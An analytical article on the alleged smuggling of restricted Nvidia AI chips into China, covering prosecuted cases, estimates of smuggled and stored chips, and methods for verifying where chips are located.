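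In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that inspectors were deceived with dummy servers that didn't work, and that the real ones had already gone to China. They also allege that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) takes both allegations from the Supermicro indictment.

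Another US indictment implies a price of about $281,000 per server. At that price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $590 million, nearly a quarter of the alleged total. The count would have reassured anyone who saw nothing else. A record of which machines were present, with proof that each one worked, would have been much harder to fake.

Checking serial numbers alone would not have been enough. Prosecutors say a recording from 18 December 2025 captured a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others swapping serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection. They allege that Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered inspectors' questions. The people under inspection knew in advance when both the company's audit and the government's inspection would take place, so they could prepare the room.

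Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing, due on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. The third defendant, Steven Chang, used to run Supermicro's Taiwanese business and remains at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia.

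Nvidia responded to the case by saying that diverted systems are a bad purchase because it provides no service or support for them. Lack of support must reduce their value, particularly for large racks that need regular maintenance. But if the allegations are true, buyers in China still wanted $2.5 billion worth of servers.

Taiwan has brought its own charges in a case involving newer hardware. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 B300 servers had entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, those 74 would hold 592 chips.

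### Operation Gatekeeper and other US cases

Operation Gatekeeper involved ordinary warehouses inside the United States. Alan Hsu, who ran the Houston company Hao Global, admitted his part in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. His group falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and their recipients. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

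At $35,000 per chip, roughly one-eighth of the server price used above, $160 million would buy about 4,600 chips.

Prosecutors say that intermediaries bought chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States, or in countries that needed no licence. The chips then went to several US warehouses, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that did not exist. The export papers falsely described the goods as generic computer parts. Storage gave the group time and privacy to disguise the chips between purchase and export.

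The Justice Department has not explained what first exposed the network. Federal authorities eventually detained some of the equipment, and they allege that Benlin Yuan, who headed the US subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, directed discussions about a story to get it released. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and sentencing was set for 18 February 2026. Authorities arrested Yuan and Fanyue Gong, a New York technology businessman, in late 2025. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to break export law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle. Both were in custody when the Justice Department announced the operation that December.

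A case in Tampa, Florida, involved a false buyer but no known storage. Prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, bought Nvidia chips for customers in China. It allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, and the government wants to confiscate the H200s.

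In another US case, the alleged scheme failed before anyone had hardware to store. Prosecutors say three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false certificates that named buyers in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The purchase fell through because of one company's compliance controls, and so did a later attempt to buy 500 servers. Authorities arrested one of the men in March 2026, and the others surrendered. In May, Gerut reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

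The seller may be best placed to catch this kind of fraud, because it can ask for evidence of a data centre and a power supply before it ships anything, while an investigator who starts after delivery has to find the servers.

A Los Angeles case shows how little officials could learn from an export check at the US border. The shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and their papers appeared valid when they left. Exports to those countries didn't need a licence at the time, so nobody at BIS would have reviewed the sale in advance. The November 2026 rule has since closed most of that gap.

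### Singapore's prosecution over false declarations

In February 2025, Singapore police arrested nine people for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* values the servers in the case at $390 million. The following month, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that he did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States to help find out, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

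In July 2026 prosecutors expanded the case by charging four companies, including Aperia International, over false claims. In November they also charged Superphi, NJ Global Financial and a Chinese citizen who held senior positions at both companies. Superphi and NJ Global Financial had bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, an average of about 22 at a time. Prosecutors allege that the two companies had reason to believe the servers came from Aperia's criminal activity.

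There are now five individual defendants and six companies. The charges concern what people in Singapore told their suppliers and what their customers had reason to believe, so the prosecution can probably succeed without finding any servers in China. But a conviction would not reveal where the 917 missing servers are.

### What part did storage play?

Bonded status does not appear to have mattered in any of these cases. The boxes at Sedenak were already inside a data centre. The alleged relabelling in Operation Gatekeeper took place in US warehouses that prosecutors do not describe as bonded. A bonded warehouse would have been an odd place to relabel chips because customs supervises it.

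Every prosecuted case involves false information, usually about the buyer or the destination. If the allegations in the Tampa case are true, false information was enough by itself. Storage seems to have been most useful when someone needed time to change the labels, or needed the hardware to appear present for an upcoming inspection.

Smugglers can also divert chips after they have been installed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account by The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used Blackwell chips that others had installed in data centres outside China. After the chips had passed inspection, the smugglers reportedly dismantled the systems and shipped them to China. The account relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has tested it in court. If it is right, even an inspector who saw the servers running could not have been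 sure that they would stay there.

Repeated checks at unpredictable times would therefore be more useful than a deadline for installing chips. An inspector could return to the same machines and confirm their identities, and technical methods might do some of this remotely. A deadline could still help to identify suspicious buyers, but it would also catch many honest ones whose buildings were finished late.

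The cost of storage is also unlikely to discourage smugglers. One reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip, while Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per chip on average. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and dates, but a difference of $16,000 per chip comes to $128,000 for an eight-chip server, far more than a few months' rent for the floor space. The owner is probably more concerned about the chips losing value while they are in storage.

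These cases are also unrepresentative, because they include only smuggling that was discovered. Investigators had recordings, text messages, bank transfers or unusually large purchases as evidence. An owner who declared a few hundred servers truthfully on import, kept them in a bonded warehouse for a year and then sold them under a false name might leave much less evidence. No known case involved a bonded warehouse, which is reasonable evidence that smugglers haven't needed one but weak evidence that none has used one.

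## How many chips are unaccounted for?

Nobody knows how many AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide, because the errors in the public figures are about as large as that number. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. No published source measures how many chips are in storage.

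### The accounting identity

In principle the calculation is a subtraction, with every term in the same unit and for the same date:

unaccounted for = produced − installed at known sites − in known inventory − in transit − scrapped.

Public production data are patchy. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). It can check these estimates against its data on how much logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026), because a designer can't ship more chips than its suppliers have packaged.

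The nearest substitute for data on installed chips is a list of owners, though it doesn't separate installed chips from those in storage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips among large companies using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of the biggest data centres. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power.

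The other terms are harder to estimate. Companies report the monetary value of their inventory but seldom say how many AI chips it includes. Customs records cover goods in transit but often don't name the chip. As for scrapped chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by its analyst Aqib Zakaria, leaves out those that have burnt out. In a worldwide ledger, an unreported dead chip can't be distinguished from a hidden one.

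Even careful counts of AI chips can contain large errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the group found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its count for "Other" owners. This had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, which is more than its median estimate for smuggling.

Subtraction makes such errors worse, because the remainder is small compared with the figures it comes from. Suppose manufacturers have produced 20 million H100e, roughly Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, and researchers find 18 million at known sites. Inventory, transit and scrap explain another 1.5 million, which leaves 500,000. If the first two figures could each be wrong by 5%, and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the remainder is

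√(1.0² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.35 million H100e.

The true remainder could be zero or well over a million. Even if researchers cut both errors to 1%, the uncertainty would be about 270,000, more than half of the estimated remainder.

Reporting delays also create a gap between chips shipped and chips counted as installed. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2 million H100e. If the figures for installed chips run one month behind those for shipments, about 670,000 H100e of Broadcom's shipments will not yet be counted as installed. Even accurate accounts will therefore show some chips as unaccounted for while the industry is growing this fast.

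### Missing, smuggled and stored chips

Chips missing from records, chips smuggled into China and chips in storage are different but overlapping groups. The table gives a few combinations.

| Chip | Missing from the books? | Smuggled into China? | In storage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in a cloud company's inventory, waiting for a building | No | No | Yes |
| Running in a small German data centre that no researcher has counted | Yes | No | No |
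| Running in Shanghai after investigators traced it | No | Yes | No |
| Boxed in a Shenzhen reseller's storeroom, unknown to investigators | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia belong to none of these groups if they are running at a known site.

The number of missing chips also depends on what counts as accounting for a chip. On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its estimate of smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data, so those chips now have a listed owner, although nobody has found most of them.

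### Chips waiting for electricity

The best-known example of lawful idle stock comes from Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast around the start of November 2025 that the company's main problem was a shortage of power and finished buildings, not of chips. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports him as saying outright that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says only that a company that can't build fast enough near a power supply "may actually have" such a stock. He then added "that is my problem today", so the remark evidently did apply to Microsoft, but neither quotation includes a number.

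Nadella said Microsoft lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings that already have power and water and are ready for machines. An estimate of Microsoft's chips based on the electrical capacity of its data centres would miss those in inventory, while one based on its purchases would include them. Subtracting the first estimate from the second would give a rough figure for idle stock, though errors of a few percent in each could easily hide several weeks' deliveries.

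By July 2026 Microsoft didn't have enough computing power for both its cloud customers and its own products, according to The Next Web. It could still have had idle chips in stock, because chips without electricity don't add computing power.

### Nearly 900,000 chips approved for China

A ledger also has to include lawful sales to China, but chips approved for sale have not necessarily been delivered. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing figures that the US government normally keeps confidential. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%.

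Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* adds that the taxi-app company DiDi received approval for 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips. It also reports that the committee's documents list several large orders as "not shipped".

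Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. By May 2026, about ten Chinese firms had clearance to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had received any, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

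An H200 counts as one H100e. According to the Federal Register, the policy covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000, so none of them can count as more than 1.33 H100e. The approvals therefore amount to between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100e. Anyone who recorded them as deliveries would add about a million H100e to China's total, most of which it doesn't have, and might later report the same chips as missing.

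Reuters reported in *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) that Nvidia planned to fill its first Chinese orders with 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock. By March 2026 the company had made 250,000 for China, according to the Institute for Progress. If few of them reached China, the rest either went to other customers or stayed in inventory. They may be one of the larger lawful stocks of recent years, but no public data show how many remain uninstalled.

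### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Because the worldwide subtraction is so imprecise, Epoch AI's April 2026 study starts from smuggling cases instead. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Epoch AI therefore makes two estimates of the quantity smuggled, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

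The diversion estimate begins with a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up 89% of the H100e total. The next largest, the Singapore case involving Aperia, adds about 10,000 H100e, and the smallest involves a college student and six A100s.

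Epoch AI then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers went to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million, but it also alleges that most of the servers went to China and that the front company could not have stored or used so many. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It applies a further discount, with a median of 20%, for inaccurate reporting in general.

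The last step accounts for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that public allegations cover between 10% and 80% of all diversion, with a median of 25%, though a footnote puts the top of the range at 60%. It has no direct evidence for this share and bases it partly on research on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. It expects a higher share to be detected than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier shipments. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

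The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The vendor range is consistent with press reports. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors that year, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips.

The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives 117,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that 82% of chips pass through vendors. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 143,000 chips for 2024. The simulation tends to produce higher totals because a few very large vendors can sell more than all the others combined. For April to July 2025, when the United States had also restricted Nvidia's weaker H20 chip,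 Epoch AI allows for vendors selling up to about 40,000 chips a year. Over both years, the median estimate for resale is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two sides, giving more weight to the diversion side because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

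The combined median is closer to 700,000, even though the 530,000 has more weight, because both sides include a minority of very high results. Suppose each side came out at 500,000 in two-thirds of draws and at 2 million in the rest. Each would have a median of 500,000, but at least one would be high in five out of nine pairs of draws, so the median of their average would be 1.25 million.

Averaging also narrows the range, because a high draw on one side is often paired with a lower one on the other. This is reasonable if the two sides have different sources of error. But they are not fully independent, because several of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

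### What the detection rate does to the total

The detection rate contributes most of the uncertainty on the diversion side, and a simplified calculation shows why. The middle column below divides the alleged 282,000 H100e by that rate. The right-hand column does the same with about 153,000 H100e, the total left after applying rough versions of Epoch AI's discounts. These keep three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others, then take 20% off the sum.

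| Share of diversion detected | Every allegation accepted | Allegations discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 H100e | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 1,128,000 H100e | 612,000 H100e |
| 80% | 353,000 H100e | 191,000 H100e |

The discounted results are close to the full diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The full model differs mainly in that it draws a new value for every input on each run, instead of fixing them, and blends the result with the resale estimate. The detection rate doesn't affect the resale estimate, so it changes the combined total less than it changes the figures in the table.

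The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes about storage, so an accurate count of Megaspeed's chips could noticeably change the estimate for all of China. If its missing chips turned out to be in a warehouse in Johor, 111,000 H100e would be removed from the database. At a detection rate of 25%, the middle column would fall by four times that, or 444,000, and the right-hand column by about 178,000.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

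Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but consistent with it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The simulation has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large volumes of servers directly from the makers, and re-export some of them. The cloud company would have working servers to show visitors and a plausible reason for keeping others in boxes.

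ChinaTalk estimated, also in April 2026, that a total of 452,000 H100e had been smuggled, about as many as the 460,000 that China bought legally from foreign suppliers. Zakaria took CNAS's 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each one as an H100e, and added 312,000 H100e from a new simulation for 2025. News of the Supermicro indictment had raised the 2025 estimate by 30%, from an earlier median of 240,000.

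| Median estimate (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | CNAS's figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The CNAS column shows Epoch AI's rerun of the CNAS model, which differs slightly from the published estimate of 140,000. The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on computing power. CNAS assumed that a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older, slower A100s, while Epoch AI put that share at about 17%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more of the recent Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does.

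This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its number of vendors and sales per vendor largely from CNAS. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and both estimates for 2025 depend heavily on the Supermicro indictment. If the press overstated the trade in 2024, all three would be too high.

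Documented cases account for only a tiny fraction of these totals. Besides the 50 shipments it found in trade data, C4ADS identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases are useful evidence that restricted chips reach such buyers, but a poor basis for estimating how many do.

### Estimates since April 2026

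Newer figures are mostly higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $281,000 per server, the price in a recent US indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 11,400 servers with 91,000 chips.

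Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but the gap doesn't prove it, because countries record goods in free trade zones differently and not every server contains AI chips. Adding the 91,000 to the April estimate would probably count many of the same machines twice.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that a much larger amount, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, had reached China. This excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The firm has not disclosed the number of chips or the mix of chip models. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each.

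That conversion assumes SemiAnalysis counted only the chips' own power. If its gigawatt figure also includes the rest of the server and the cooling, each Blackwell chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts, and the total falls to 750,000 chips, or about 1.9 million H100e. That is still above the top of Epoch AI's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may also cover most of 2026.

Two other published figures warrant caution. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI's April study gives a median of 466,000 for those years and an upper bound of about 1.1 million. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026, but that figure comes from the Institute for Progress's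 assumption that smugglers take 4% of planned US output.

Rented chips are a separate and probably larger source of computing power for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in clusters big enough to train advanced models. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, so researchers know where it is. The ChinaTalk article also reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without action, so those chips shouldn't be counted.

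### Has anyone measured chips in storage?

The closest thing to a count of stored chips comes from CNAS, which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. CNAS calculated an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have advertised the same servers, or servers they only hoped to obtain. The search also covered only goods for sale in China, so it would have missed chips that a buyer in Malaysia or Dubai was keeping for later.

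Idle chips also appear in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, in which Nick Corvino estimates China's computing power from the work its AI companies do. Corvino calculates that this work requires at least 558,000 H100e. To allow for chips that are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online, he assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment:

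558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

This matches the total Zakaria reached for ChinaTalk by adding up supplies, and the two did not compare numbers until they had finished. But Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The central case's 2.2 million H100e of idle capacity follows from the assumed 20%, and it includes installed chips that are between jobs. Corvino does not separately estimate how many chips are in boxes.

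## How can the location of a chip be checked, including one that is switched off?

If a chip is running and connected to a network, timing its reply to a message can show roughly where it is, because the reply can't travel faster than light. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so someone has to visit it, demand that the owner send it in, or require the owner to switch it on from time to time.

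### Timing a signed reply

The main technique is delay-based location verification, which many writers call ping-based. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* worked it out for AI chips in 2024 (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank). It has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
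2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Every chip has a different key.
3. The chip sends back the signed number, and the server stops the timer.
4. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, the owner can't record a reply and play it back later. The timing depends only on the server's clock, so the chip's own clock doesn't need to be accurate.

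The maximum distance follows from

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2,

where the division by two allows for the message travelling both ways. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. Each further millisecond adds 100 km.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this maximum. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply, which sells location checks, explains that cables go round mountains and that busy networks and data-centre equipment delay messages. The chip also needs time to sign. All these delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so they may stop an honest owner from proving where a chip is, but they don't help a smuggler make a distant chip look close. Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within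 the maximum distance calculated for each server.

### Johor or Shenzhen?

Southern Malaysia and southern China are easy to tell apart this way. Singapore is next to the Malaysian state of Johor but about 2,600 km from Shenzhen. A reply to a Singapore server from Shenzhen would therefore take at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200,000 = 0.026 seconds, or 26 milliseconds.

A chip in Johor might respond to a server's signal in 5 milliseconds, which would place it within 500 km of that server. Even if a poor network slowed the response to 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,000 km, which would still exclude Shenzhen.

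Timing can't reliably distinguish Johor from Singapore, which are about a kilometre apart at the causeway. Since 19 November 2026, an owner may need a US licence to move a server from one to the other. Timing is also difficult to use in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a reply that reaches a server there after 2 milliseconds could have come from either country.

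### Relays, fast links and stolen keys

Suppose a smuggler leaves a computer in Johor to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it must forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the relay can't make the chip appear closer than it is.

GeoComply says it is physically impossible for a faster connection to make a chip look closer than it is, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists private fibre and high-speed links among the ways to evade the check. Whether a faster connection helps seems to depend on the speed that the verifier assumes. If the verifier allows for winding cables by counting each millisecond of delay as only 50 km, a smuggler's direct private line can be faster than assumed, and a 26-millisecond reply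 from Shenzhen will appear to come from at most 1,300 km away. If the verifier instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, no link can be faster. The circle that could contain the chip is then 50% wider than it would be using the speed of light in fibre, but a 10-millisecond reply still places the chip within 1,500 km, which is well short of the distance to Shenzhen.

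An owner can also delay a chip's replies deliberately. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a slow reply does not show that a chip is outside a forbidden region. A verifier should therefore treat a slow chip as unverified, not distant. An owner could also cheat by taking control of a landmark server, which would let them report any response time they like. GeoComply's remedy is to have the servers time one another regularly.

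Stealing the key is more serious, because a decoy in Johor with a copy of it could sign every challenge immediately while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. GeoComply describes the key as impossible to extract, but Tee and Happel (2026) disagree in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, noting that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Compute system, which protects the keys, to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might read a key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Each chip has its own key, though, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys unless they found a flaw common to all the chips.

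Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they do so differs from chip to chip. They ran it 480 times on 24 H200s. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100%. The result is preliminary because they tested so few chips, and they have not tested whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport or a change of temperature.

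Each run is also slow, taking about 2.9 seconds. A variation of just 1%, or 29 milliseconds, would make the distance uncertain by 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Johor to Shenzhen. For now, the fingerprint may work better for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for locating it from a distance.

### What current chips and software can do

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 already has the secure hardware needed for location checks, so manufacturers could add them with a software update. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary working version of such a check for the H100.

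Few trials have published how precisely they could locate a chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* narrowed the position of a rented Nvidia B200 to 79 km, in a region with many landmark servers, and that of an older V100, whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, to 298 km. Either would be precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. But the trial relied on cooperative hosts, and the paper acknowledges that a host can refuse to run the program or cut the power.

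Nvidia introduced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Customers could choose whether to use it, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the requirement as covering only certain foreign providers.

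A requirement of this kind would probably have covered Megaspeed and revealed the location of the chips it was running. But the software can't locate a chip in an unopened box, and a buyer that isn't a neocloud may not have to install the software.

A chip's internet address is weaker evidence of its location than a timed, signed reply. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s through monitoring pages that their operators had left open to the public, at addresses registered in China. Lava warned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China while the chips were elsewhere (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 2026). A quick signed reply to a server in Shenzhen would have shown that the chips were nearby.

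### Why silence proves little

Location checks work only on chips that are installed and connected. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the checks therefore reveal little about chips that are being shipped or stored in a warehouse.

If a chip doesn't reply to the landmark servers, it may be in its box in Johor, broken, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. It may also be running in Shenzhen behind a firewall that blocks the servers.

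The number of chips that stop responding can help show whether faults are the cause. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to faults. If 500 stopped responding, faults would not be a plausible explanation. The operator might still have taken them out of service to move them to a new building, so someone would have to check in person.

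### Deadlines, regular contact and permissions that expire

A licence could limit how long new chips go unchecked by requiring each one to complete a location check in the approved country within, say, 90 days of delivery. This is less strict than a deadline for installing the chips, because an owner whose building isn't ready could unpack the servers a few at a time, connect each one to power and a network for a few minutes, and put it back. This is tedious but possible with an air-cooled eight-chip server, and much harder with a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips.

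A first contact shows only where the chip was that day. Smugglers can move chips after an inspection, as they reportedly did for DeepSeek, so a chip would have to respond again at intervals. If it must respond every 90 days, its disappearance can go unnoticed for about that long at most. Unpacking 1,000 boxed servers four times a year would be very inconvenient for their owner. A sensible licence might let the owner declare the servers as stored, give their serial numbers and address, and accept visits instead.

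BIS can attach conditions like these to an individual licence, and the November 2026 rule has given it many more opportunities to do so. It can't use a licence to impose them on a shipment that doesn't require one.

Expiring permissions would shift the burden of proving a chip's location to its owner. The chip would work only with a current authorisation from its manufacturer, so hiding it from the landmark servers would eventually make it unusable. A chip can't track time without power, so at start-up it could generate a random number and stay disabled until the manufacturer had signed that number. A smuggled chip would therefore still need permission to run after five years in storage.

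Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to propose something close to this in 2027. His bill would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. This would be the most effective remedy for storage, at least for new chips, but also the most dangerous. A fault at the manufacturer could stop data centres around the world, and so could a thief who stole its signing key. Foreign governments would reasonably see the requirement as an American off switch. Chips already sold without the licence check would keep working without a licence unless their owners agreed to install it.

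### Seals, trackers, cameras and returned chips

Other methods check the crate or the building that holds the chips. An inspector could count the servers in a crate, then close it with a numbered seal that breaks if anyone opens the crate. On the next visit, the inspector would only need to check the seal. Seals suit long storage well because nobody has much reason to open the crate, but they can't show whether the crate is in the warehouse between visits.

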